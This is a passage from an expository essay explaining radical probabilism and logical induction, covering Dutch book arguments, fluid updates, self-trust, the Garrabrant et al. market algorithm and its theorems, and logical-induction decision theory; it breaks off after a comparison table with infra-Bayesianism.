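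The order-dependence of Jeffrey's rule is not always a fault. If "60%" is the agent's probability for A given everything considered so far, it already reflects the earlier evidence about B. Starting from 52%, the agent then needs new evidence of only about 1.4:1 to reach 60%. It is a mistake to treat two instructions to "raise A to 60%" as the same evidence when the agent starts from different probabilities. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of new to old odds, measures the evidence separately from the starting probability. Jeffrey (1993), in *From Logical Empiricism to Radical Probabilism*, compares this factor with the "relevance quotient" Q(A)/P(A), the corresponding ratio of probabilities.

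Bayes factors are especially useful for combining expert opinions. In Demski's example, someone wants to know whether humans or aliens made an ancient artefact, and starts with odds of 3:1 in favour of humans. A metallurgist reports test results that are four times as likely if the artefact came from Earth. An anthropologist judges its style to be twice as likely if aliens made it. The combined odds are (3 · 4 · 1) : (1 · 1 · 2), or 6:1 for humans. The person asking can work this out without knowing anything about metallurgy. The calculation assumes that the two reports are independent. If both experts had relied on the same inscription, multiplying their Bayes factors would count some of the evidence twice.

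### What the bookie has to know

The scientist waiting for the eclipse can illustrate the Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule. She gives probability 0.5 to the starlight bending, and probability 0.4 to her theory if it does. Suppose that after seeing it bend, she would instead give her theory probability 0.6. A bookie who knows this can make three trades with her.

1. Before the eclipse, the bookie pays her $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the theory is true. If the light does not bend, they cancel the ticket and she returns the $40.
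2. Also before the eclipse, she pays the bookie $10 for a ticket worth $20 if the light bends.
3. If the light bends, the bookie sells the first ticket back to her for $60.

If the light bends, the bookie gains $20 on the first ticket and loses $10 on the second. If the light goes straight, the bookie keeps the $10. The scientist loses $10 either way, although each trade was fair by her own probabilities at the time. If she were going to lower her probability for the theory to 0.2 instead, the bookie could win by reversing the first and third trades.

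The bookie must therefore know beforehand which way she will deviate from 0.4. Suppose she doesn't know this herself. If the light bends, she will spend a week working through the mathematics and may end up at either 0.6 or 0.2. If the bookie makes the trades listed above and she ends up at 0.2, the bookie loses $30. A bookie who could foresee her conclusion would still win, but only by knowing something she doesn't, and a Dutch book shows irrationality only if the bookie knows no more than the agent.

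Demski concludes that the argument applies only to updates that the agent can predict. If an agent knows how it will respond to evidence of which it will be certain, it must plan to use Bayes' rule. If it knows how it will respond but may not become certain of the evidence, its response must be rigid, which leads to Jeffrey's rule. If it does not know how it will respond, Bayes' rule still holds on average:

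E_n[P_m(H) | E] = P_n(H | E)

Here P_n is the agent's present distribution, P_m is its distribution at a later time, when it will know whether E is true, and E_n is the expected value according to its present beliefs. In the example, the scientist must think later probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 equally likely, conditional on the light bending. If she thinks 0.6 more likely, she should already give the theory a probability above 0.4 conditional on the light bending. Demski adds that this law may need further conditions, depending on how one formalises the theory.

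The argument for Jeffrey's rule needs its own assumption, that the agent learns only about a proposition p. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) considers an agent that receives some evidence about p tomorrow, learns whether p is true the day after, and learns about nothing else along the way. If q has probability 0.9 given p and 0.2 given not-p, it must have one of these two probabilities on the final day. If tomorrow's evidence raises the probability of p to 0.6, q must then have probability 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.62 tomorrow, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

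### Fluid updates

Demski uses the term "fluid update" for a change of belief that does not satisfy rigidity. In the starting table, A has probability 60% given B. Suppose that after an hour's thought, the agent realises that A and B are unrelated and puts 25% in each cell. A and B still have probability 50% each, but the probability of A given B has fallen from 60% to 50%. Applying Jeffrey's rule to B cannot produce this change, because the rule does not change probabilities conditional on B. Applying it to A fails for the same reason.

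Agents typically make fluid updates when they can't work out their response in advance. Someone may have already decided that if they saw little green men land in the garden, they would conclude that they were hallucinating. Few people have decided how they would respond to a convincing proof that P = NP, and most would have to study it first. *Radical Probabilism* also gives more ordinary examples, such as lowering a probability after noticing that one has often been overconfident, or losing faith in a hypothesis after a run of surprises, even without a better hypothesis to replace it.

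Another example comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 10^−100 and then sees evidence that favours it by 10^10 to 1. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of about 10^−90, which is still negligible. Yudkowsky argues that the agent should instead question whether it was right to assign such a small probability.

A single fluid update can replace almost any distribution with any other. The only change Demski rules out is raising a probability from zero. The remaining constraints concern how an agent's beliefs at different times relate to each other.

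### Trusting one's later beliefs

Skyrms starts from prices at different times rather than from the probability axioms. If a ticket is certain to sell for between 30 and 60 cents tomorrow, its price today must also lie in that range. Otherwise a trader could make a riskless profit by trading it today and reversing the trade tomorrow. The probability axioms follow as a special case, which depends on the extra assumption that the truth will eventually be known and tickets will pay out according to classical truth values.

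The same approach yields a condition of self-trust. Consider two tickets. Ticket S pays $1 if the agent's probability for X tomorrow is 0.8. Ticket T pays $1 if its probability tomorrow is 0.8 and X is also true. If tomorrow's probability turns out to be something else, both tickets are worthless. If it is 0.8, S is worth $1 and T is worth 80 cents. T must therefore cost 80% as much as S today. If S costs 25 cents and T only 15, a bookie can buy one T for 15 cents and sell four-fifths of an S for 20. Tomorrow the two cancel out, whatever happens, and the bookie keeps 5 cents. In general,

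P_n(X | P_m(X) = y) = y

If the agent learned only that its later probability for X would be y, it should adopt y now. Averaging over all the possible values of y gives the expectation condition:

P_n(X) = E_n[P_m(X)]

The agent's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, which makes the sequence of its probabilities a martingale. Demski gives a separate betting argument for this. Suppose the agent's probability for X is 0.5 today, but it expects tomorrow's probability to be 0.6 on average. Today, a bookie buys a $1 ticket on X from the agent for 50 cents. The bookie also sells the agent, for 60 cents, a certificate that pays the agent's probability for X tomorrow, in dollars. Tomorrow, the bookie sells the ticket back to the agent for the same amount that the certificate pays out, and so keeps the 10-cent difference between today's two prices.

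Both arguments are classical Dutch books. The bookie takes no risk and needs to know only the agent's current prices, not how it will update. However, the profit depends on the agent trading again at its later prices. Demski imagines a psychedelic pill that changes someone's beliefs at random. A person who expects to take it and become convinced of X has no reason to believe X now, even if a bookie could exploit their later self. Demski therefore limits self-trust to beliefs reached by a process of thinking that the agent endorses, but the betting argument does not identify that process. Two people may each reason well by their own standards without trusting each other's conclusions, so it might be irrational for either to replace their own future beliefs with the other's.

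Demski also warns that the self-trust equation is slightly too strong. Let X be the statement that tomorrow's probability for X will be below 0.5. If the agent learned that this probability would be 0.4, X would be certainly true, but the equation would give it a probability of only 0.4.

### Convergence and calibration

The arguments for two further conditions, convergence and calibration, need a bookie who is willing to risk money. Convergence requires the agent's probability for each proposition to settle down eventually. Demski argues that if it doesn't, a bookie can repeatedly buy a ticket when its price is low and sell it back when the price is high. For example, when the agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin has a probability of 1/3 for the 2/3 hypothesis, the bookie buys a $1 ticket on that hypothesis for about 33 cents, then sells it back when the probability reaches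 2/3. With probability 1, this happens infinitely often, and the bookie gains about 33 cents each time.

But the bookie does not know that the coin is fair. If the 1/3 hypothesis is true, the price may sink towards zero and leave the bookie with a worthless ticket. According to the agent's own beliefs, the price has an even chance of reaching 2/3 before settling at zero. The bookie is therefore as likely to lose 33 cents as to gain 33 cents, and the agent has no reason to refuse the bet. Demski's argument works in logical induction, the algorithmic version of radical probabilism. Logical induction counts an agent as exploitable if a bookie can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount.

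Skyrms derives convergence differently. A probability is always between 0 and 1, and by the martingale convergence theorem, a bounded martingale converges with probability 1, given the standard assumption that probabilities add up over infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities. He reports that Zabell proved a version without this assumption in 2002.

However, "probability 1" here means probability according to the agent. The agent in the coin example obeys the expectation condition and is certain that its beliefs will converge, but it is wrong. It therefore meets the conditions of Skyrms's theorem but fails Demski's stronger standard. Radical probabilism can appear to guarantee more than Bayes' rule, even though it starts by removing assumptions, because Demski's version adds the requirement that the agent resist bookies who risk money.

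Calibration requires that events to which the agent gives probability 80% happen about 80% of the time. Suppose they happen 90% of the time. A bookie can offer the agent 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if such an event happens. The agent will sell, because it values the ticket at 80 cents, and the bookie will earn an average of 5 cents a ticket. The bookie could still lose money on any particular batch, and must first notice the pattern and then bet that it will continue. Demski says that logical induction treats this as a valid Dutch book, but he is unsure whether other versions of radical probabilism do.

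### Could every change come from hidden evidence?

An orthodox Bayesian can object that these agents are ordinary Bayesians whose evidence we cannot see. Demski illustrates this with a perfectly Bayesian roommate. Someone who lives with the roommate but lacks access to the roommate's sensory experience would see the roommate's opinions change without any apparent rule. Those opinions still obey the expectation condition, and every change has an exact explanation.

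The mathematics supports the objection. Any coherent change that does not raise a probability from zero is a Jeffrey update on a sufficiently fine division of the possibilities, and also an update on suitable virtual evidence. When the agent in the table realised that A and B were unrelated, its probabilities changed as if it had received 3:2 evidence that exactly one of them was true. Skyrms shows that the agent can even be said to condition on a proposition, because once it has probabilities about its future probabilities, coherence requires it to condition on what those turn out to be.

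But these descriptions do not help the agent decide what to believe. The agent can calculate the ratio of 3:2 only by comparing the old table with the new one, and the proposition "my probabilities are now 25% each" already states the new beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the agent's earlier beliefs determine how it should respond to each piece of evidence. Jeffrey makes a related point about his own rule: using it on the finest possible division of cases is "simply to start over from scratch". The Bayesian redescription is always available, and it is a good reason to accept the expectation condition, but it doesn't show that the agent observed anything or could have used Bayes' rule to find its new beliefs.

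### Does a designed system have certain observations?

Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red. In a dialogue by Demski, an orthodox Bayesian looks for something the viewer is certain of, suggesting first the experience of seeing the cloth, then the light reaching the eye, then the signals from individual retinal cells. The character Jeffrey replies that the viewer has no detailed knowledge of the light, and that the eye and brain have already processed the signals, adding noise at every stage.

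This reply is less convincing for a machine. An engineer can treat a camera's output as the observation, so that the system is certain of the bits it received but still uncertain about the cloth. An artificial agent can therefore satisfy certainty of observations by design. Demski answers that the designer also chooses what feedback the agent learns from, and need not limit it to sensor readings. He concedes that Jeffrey shows how to talk without a boundary between observer and world, but not exactly how to build a system without one.

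The objection does little to defend the other two assumptions that radical probabilism drops. A system with perfect sensors can still revise its beliefs about a mathematical question without new data, and it may be unable to predict the result without doing the calculation. A clear sensor boundary makes Jeffrey's argument from perception less important for designed agents, but it does not affect Demski's argument from time spent thinking.

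### Does the theory give any guidance?

A theory that permits almost any update may seem useless to someone who wants to know what to believe. The orthodox Bayesian in Demski's dialogue sees a dilemma here, arguing that useful advice must be a rule, but a rule makes updates predictable, and predictable updates must be rigid to avoid a Dutch book.

The flaw in this argument is that an agent can follow a definite rule without being able to predict the result. For example, an agent might adopt whatever probability a long-running program outputs. The program determines the answer, but if the agent has no faster method, it can't know the answer until the program finishes. Its update is then unpredictable in the sense that matters for the Dutch book.

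In an earlier paper, *The structure of radical probabilism*, Skyrms argues that coherence over time is enough to establish the value of knowledge. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.3 and the agent leaves the umbrella at home, with expected utility 7. Suppose it expects further thought to move its estimate to 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. At 0.1 it would leave the umbrella, with expected utility 9, and at 0.5 it would carry it, with utility 6. The average is 7.5, which is higher than 7, so further thought is worthwhile if it has no downside, even though the agent cannot say beforehand what reasons it will find.

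*Radical Probabilism Revisited*, an essay in memory of Jeffrey, considers two philosophical versions of the complaint. The first is that someone who regards probabilities as subjective cannot consistently call some judgements better than others. The second is that the resulting decision theory has no normative force. The essay argues that Jeffrey's view can meet both challenges. The expectation condition partly answers the first, because an agent that trusts its future thinking has a reason to prefer its later judgements to its present ones.

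But these conditions give an agent little guidance. Convergence and calibration are long-run properties, so an agent can have terrible beliefs for any finite length of time and still satisfy both. Self-trust requires the agent to defer to good thinking but doesn't define good thinking. Demski compares beliefs in Jeffrey's theory to a particle drifting in a fluid. The theory describes how the particle moves but doesn't explain the fluid that pushes it.

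## How does logical induction turn this view into an algorithm?

Radical probabilism constrains how an agent's probabilities at different times fit together, but it does not generate those probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does. The program assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises them day by day, often in ways that nobody could predict without running it.

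### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will print. If the output depends on a coin toss they did not see, they cannot work it out by thinking alone. But if the program prints 1 when the 87,653rd digit of π is odd and 0 when it is even, they can work out the output with enough thought, without observing anything new.

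The standard axioms require logical omniscience, so they do not allow an agent to be uncertain about the digit. If the agent has not calculated whether the digit is a 7, a probability of about 10% seems more sensible than 0 or 1, but the axioms do not explain why.

Any bookie who knows a theorem that the agent has missed can make a Dutch book against the agent, so Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but allow bookies only the strategies that an efficient program can produce. They count a strategy as successful only if it makes unlimited gains while risking a limited amount.

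### Prices, traders and worlds

A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell shares in φ that day.

The agent receives theorems from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of sentences. For example, the list D_n for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Good prices should reflect which sentences will appear on this list before they do.

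A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are impossible. For example, some make "1 + 1 = 2" false until the deductive process outputs that sentence.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into numbers of shares to buy or sell. A program must be able to write the formula down in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. After day n, the trader's net worth in world W is

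Σ_{i ≤ n} Σ_φ T_i(φ) · (W(φ) − P_i(φ))

where T_i(φ) is the number of shares in φ that it bought on day i (negative if it sold), and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise.

The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

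Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process publishes the sentence on day 20. After day 19, the trader's worst plausible net worth is −$9.50, since all 19 shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 20, the trader has spent $10 on 20 shares that are now worth $20 in every plausible world. It then gains 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market. If the price had instead risen to $1 on day 25 and stayed there, the trader's profit would have stopped at $12. The criterion allows this because it rules out only unlimited losses for the market.

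A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents each and 10 in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

The prices depend on the traders' strategies, which depend on the prices. This circularity could make it impossible to set prices that no trader can exploit. For example, let χ be the sentence "the price of χ is less than 50 cents". A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above makes money at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such strategies by requiring the number of shares traded to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then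 make no trade at some price in between.

With one trader and one sentence, the right price is easy to find. If the trader buys 10 · (0.6 − p) shares in φ when the price is p, the algorithm sets p to 0.6 and the trader buys nothing. If the trader buys one share at any price, the algorithm charges $1, the most that a share can be worth.

For many sentences, the algorithm looks for prices that the following adjustment leaves unchanged:

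new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares in φ that the trader buys

cutting off the result at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that such prices exist, because the adjustment is a continuous map from a cube to itself. At these prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world.

The full algorithm works as follows.

1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program writes down a valid strategy for the day within the limit, the trader follows that strategy, and otherwise it does nothing. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list, and the kth one starts trading on day k.
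2. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy that can never lose more than $b in any plausible world. It does this by scaling down trades that would risk more than the copy has left. If a copy with a budget of $2 may already have lost $1.50, it can risk only another 50 cents.
3. It multiplies the trades of each copy by 2^(−k−b) and adds them together. The products b · 2^(−k−b) sum to 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
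4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's trades on day n would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. If some trader in the list exploited the market, its losses would be limited, and its copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 in total on all the others, so its own gains would be unlimited. That would contradict the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

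The result resembles a Bayesian mixture in which traders take the place of hypotheses. Suppose that at price p, a trader who values φ at $0.80 buys 10 · (0.8 − p) shares, and another who values it at $0.40 buys 30 · (0.4 − p). Together they buy 20 − 40p shares, which is zero at a price of $0.50, so the market price is a weighted average of their valuations. At that price, the first trader buys 3 shares and the second sells 3. If φ turns out to be true, the seller loses $1.50 and has less left to bet with. Unlike a hypothesis, though, a trader can bet on one pattern and ignore the rest of mathematics.

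### Limits and patterns

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and to resist exploitation. They then proved that every logical inductor has many other properties that earlier researchers had wanted. Throughout, Γ stands for the axioms, which must be consistent, and the deductive process must eventually rule out exactly the worlds inconsistent with Γ.

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). The previous section's argument about buying low and selling high applies, as long as the trader never holds more than one share. Otherwise it might buy 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, and its risk would grow without limit.

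The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. They are 1 for theorems of Γ and 0 for sentences that Γ refutes. If Γ refutes "φ and ψ", the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limits for φ and ψ. On any day, however, the prices may be incoherent. *Radical Probabilism* notes that logical induction therefore relaxes static rationality, which Jeffrey's theory keeps.

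If Γ neither proves nor refutes φ, the limit of φ's price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell to zero. A trader starting with $1 could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but φ would remain true in some plausible world, where the trader would own ever more shares worth $1 each.

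As a result, a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true generalisations, however many instances it confirms. For example, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" tends to 1 as n grows, but the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not, because the axioms cannot prove it. This limitation is unavoidable because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation whose every instance it confirms.

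Getting theorems right eventually is easy. An agent could give every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proved it. The more useful guarantee is that a logical inductor recognises patterns among theorems before it sees the proofs. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞

and the corresponding prices for a sequence of refutable sentences tend to 0. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each input n, someone can prove that the output is one of the three by running the program, which may take far more than n days. The sentence that states this is short, however. If its price on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. After some finite number of such mistakes, the price on day n must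 stay above 90 cents.

A similar theorem covers relationships between sentences. By day n, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must sum to nearly $1, even if nobody can yet tell which sentence is true. More generally, the prices come to satisfy every linear inequality that holds between the truth values of sentences, provided that an efficient program can write the inequalities down.

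### Calibration and apparent randomness

When a sequence of true and false sentences has no pattern that the agent can detect, good probabilities should match the frequency of truth. Suppose that an efficient program can write down the sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, and that Γ settles every sentence in it. Consider the days on which P_n(φ_n) lies between, say, 0.79 and 0.81. If there are infinitely many such days, and the proportion of true sentences among them converges, it converges to a number in that range. (The exact theorem counts days near the edges of the range only partially, to keep the traders' strategies continuous.)

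If the proportion does not converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning close to the range. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. Each new cluster makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so at the end of a cluster the proportion of true sentences is above 90% or below 10%. An agent that cannot predict the digits is right to give each sentence a probability of 50%, though it will look badly calibrated most of the time.

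Calibration alone is a weak property, because an agent can fake it by giving 80% both to claims it is sure of and to less likely claims that balance them out. By a stronger theorem, no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence on which the average price is predictably too high or too low, as long as someone could efficiently check each chosen sentence before the next one comes up.

There is also a theorem about sequences that look random. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences is p in the long run, and remains p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even one that uses the market's own prices. For such a sequence,

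P_n(φ_n) → p as n → ∞

This explains the 10% for an unknown digit of π. Let φ_n be the sentence "the digit of π in position A(n) is a 7", where A grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digit by day n. If these digits are hard to predict, which nobody has proved, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. The price of each sentence later goes to $0 or $1, once the agent has had time to work out the digit. Another version of the theorem that allows for delays in learning the answers gives the expected 50% in the example with clusters.

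### Feeding in observations

Everything so far is about mathematics. To handle observations, a designer can add new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … that the axioms do not mention, and let b_n mean that the nth bit from a sensor is 1. The agent can then condition its prices on the bits it has seen, using the usual ratio:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

Early prices can be so incoherent that this ratio exceeds 100%. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap it at 100%. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor on ψ still gives a logical inductor, with ψ as an extra axiom. The same holds if the agent conditions on one more sentence each day.

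On any one day, this is the ordinary formula for conditional probability, but the prices change as the agent thinks. Before the eclipse, the scientist's price for "the theory is true and the light bends" is 20 cents and her price for "the light bends" is 50 cents, so her probability for the theory given that the light bends is 0.4. Suppose she then does a week of mathematics, and the first price rises to 30 cents while the second stays at 50. When she conditions on the light bending, she now gets 0.6. Her conditional probability has changed, so this is a fluid update, and the algorithm has produced it by a definite rule.

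Logical inductors also learn from data in a very general way. The universal semimeasure M is Ray Solomonoff's idealised prior over sequences of bits, which gives some weight to every computable pattern and more weight to simpler ones. For any logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite sequence of bits σ,

P_∞(σ) > C · M(σ)

No such inequality holds in the other direction, so in this sense the logical inductor is strictly more open-minded. The result is about prices after unlimited thought, so Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, claim universal empirical induction only "given enough time to think". The theorem about conditioning on a new sentence each day also requires that an efficient program could generate the sentences, which may not be true of a stream of physical data. The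 algorithm would still run on such a stream, since it uses only the sentences published so far. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one can give a logical inductor a source of random bits but do not develop the idea.

### Expected values of numbers the agent cannot compute

An agent choosing an action needs expected values as well as probabilities. A logically uncertain variable, or LUV, is a formula that Γ proves to be true of exactly one number, though the agent may not know which. Examples include "the output of this program on input 7", for a program that always halts, and "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise".

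For a LUV X between 0 and 1, the expectation with precision k is

E(X) = (1/k) · Σ P("X > i/k"), for i from 0 to k − 1

With k = 4, suppose the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents. The expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6. On day n, the agent uses k = n, so the precision improves over time. The formula above can never exceed 1, whereas incoherent prices could push the more familiar average over possible values out of range. For example, if the agent gave probability 0.9 both to X being about 0.7 and to X being about 0.8, that average would be 1.35.

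These expectations converge, and the theorems about patterns, calibration and pseudorandom sequences have versions for LUVs. Expectations also become approximately additive. If Γ proves that Z = X + Y for every member of an efficiently generated sequence, the expectation of Z approaches the sum of the expectations of X and Y.

An agent can therefore have an expectation for a utility that it cannot calculate. Let U be 1 if a certain program ever halts and 0 otherwise. If the program never halts but Γ cannot prove this, the expectation of U converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. For any computable function f, the agent still comes to expect that the program won't halt within f(n) steps.

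### Trust in later prices

The agent's own future price for a sentence is a LUV too, since a formula defines it and the agent usually cannot compute it yet. The expectation condition from the previous section therefore has an exact counterpart. If f(n) is a later day and an efficient program generates the sentences φ_n, then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)] → 0 as n → ∞

Self-trust again needs an exception for sentences such as "tomorrow's probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Logical induction makes room for the exception by using a gradual condition. Let I be 0 if the later price is at most p, rise steadily to 1 as the later price goes from p to p + δ, and stay at 1 above that. Write 1(φ) for the LUV that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem says that, up to an error that tends to zero,

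E_n[1(φ_n) · I] ≥ p · E_n[I]

Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least p. The agent can still disagree with its later self about the sentence above. If it supposes that tomorrow it will give the sentence a probability of exactly 0.5, it now gives the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would then be false. If it supposes only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it now gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

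A sentence can also refer to its own price. If χ_n is the claim that its own price on day n will be below 80 cents, that price tends to 80 cents as n grows. The price gets so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below 80 cents, and the sentence looks 80% likely to be true.

### Asymptotic guarantees and impractical running times

Almost all of these theorems describe what happens as n grows, and none guarantees good prices on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first million years, and still satisfy the criterion.

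There is also no general way to compute how long a theorem's price takes to settle near 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε, and output a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for an ε such that the price is at or below 1 − ε on some later day than the program's output. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so the supposed program can't exist.

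The algorithm is also too slow to use. To check a candidate set of prices, it tries every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 independent sentences, that is about 10^30 combinations per candidate, and there may be a huge number of candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues aimed for clear proofs rather than speed, and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Using a narrower class of traders would make the algorithm faster, but it would learn fewer patterns. The algorithm also has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about.

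*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the 2016 framework as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes the idea beyond formal mathematics, using bounded Dutch books to define and train understanding in language models. It treats a model's probability of answering "yes" as a price, and requires the price to stay the same when a question appears in another format or language. Its measure of exploitability is the largest profit a bookie can guarantee by trading at most one share in total. For instance, if a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a bookie can sell the model half a share in each, collect 60 cents and pay out 50, so the model's exploitability is at least 0.1. The paper then restricts the bookies to bounded classes, as logical induction does. The measure covers a finite set of statements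 at one time, so it tests whether a model's answers are consistent but does not provide the long-run guarantees of logical induction.

### Choosing actions

LUVs suggest a simple way to turn these beliefs into decisions. In logical-induction decision theory, or LIDT, as Demski formulates it, a LUV U stands for the agent's utility. On each day n, the agent chooses

the action a that maximises E_n[U | the agent takes a on day n]

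This is a form of evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence. To calculate the conditional expectation, for each i it divides the price of "the agent takes a, and U > i/k" by the price of "the agent takes a", then averages the results.

The method fails when the agent never takes an action. Suppose it chooses between two buttons every day. The left button pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the right button would pay 1 with probability 0.9. The market prices "the agent presses right" at 0.1 cents and "the agent presses right and wins" at 0.01 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a conditional expectation of 0.1 for the right button, so the agent presses left.

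A trader could bet that the estimate is too low by buying one share in "presses right and wins" and selling a tenth of a share in "presses right", at no net cost. But if the agent presses left, both sentences are false and the trader makes nothing. The low estimate ensures that the agent never presses right, so the mistake can last forever without any trader exploiting it. The other theorems do not help either, because they allow errors that shrink towards zero. Both prices are close to zero here, so a tiny error in one of them can change their ratio completely. An increase of 0.08 cents in the price of "presses right and wins" would raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.9.

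For the same reason, the theorem about conditioning gives no protection. The theorem guarantees that conditioning on ψ produces a logical inductor for Γ with ψ added. If Γ refutes "the agent presses right today", adding that sentence makes the axioms inconsistent. Soon there is no plausible world left in which a trader could profit, so every set of prices meets the criterion.

One remedy is to make the agent explore. If the agent pressed the right button on a random 1% of days, the trader above would make an average of 80 cents each time, so the low estimate could not last. But Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent forced to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. The environment might also detect exploratory actions and punish only those. Exploration would then reveal little about the same actions taken deliberately.

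Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, but nobody has shown that such an agent would explore enough. He suggests that a proof would have to assume that the agent gets good feedback about its utility and that no action is catastrophic, or at least that the agent is nearly certain none is. He poses the problem for a related rule in which the agent keeps separate estimates of what each action would cause. But he also argues that a bookie can exploit an agent whose estimates differ from its conditional expectations. Conditional expectations also cause a problem in a case called Troll Bridge, where an agent that uses them refuses to cross a bridge whatever its initial beliefs.

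Logical induction therefore has no general regret bound for actions. Its theorems limit how badly the agent can predict, and Demski leaves open how far they would extend to its payoffs. He sketches one case in which they might. An agent repeatedly plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that predicts its decisions perfectly but cannot predict a random device. One of the agent's options is to let the device pick each move with probability 1/3. A trader bets that no option will do better than this one in the long run. If the trader does well, the agent should come to choose the random option, whose payoff it has learned. If the trader does badly, some other option must have a higher payoff, which means the opponent is playing poorly. Either way, the agent eventually does at least as well as by randomising. Demski has not proved this, and even a complete proof along these lines might not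 limit how many rounds the agent would lose first.

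## Where do the two theories agree and disagree?

Both theories let an agent learn one regularity without modelling the rest of the world. Appel and Kosoy point out that logical inductors also work when no hypothesis describes the environment perfectly. They mention *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, which reformulates logical inductors for observations drawn from any probability distribution. Their own project began as an attempt to write up Kosoy's earlier posts on incomplete models. In the table comparing the two theories, logical induction represents radical probabilism.

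| | Infra-Bayesianism | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Object of belief | A prior over credal sets or infradistributions | One price for each sentence on each day |
| Rule of change | An update rule that also counts payoffs in excluded branches | Any change of prices that keeps the market unexploitable |
| Guarantee | Low regret against every true model in a learnable class | No efficient trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk |
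| Computation | Polynomial time in a few narrow cases | Computable, but far too slow to use |
| Treatment of logic | Proofs have no special role | The prices of theorems tend to $1 |

### A rule for every second bit

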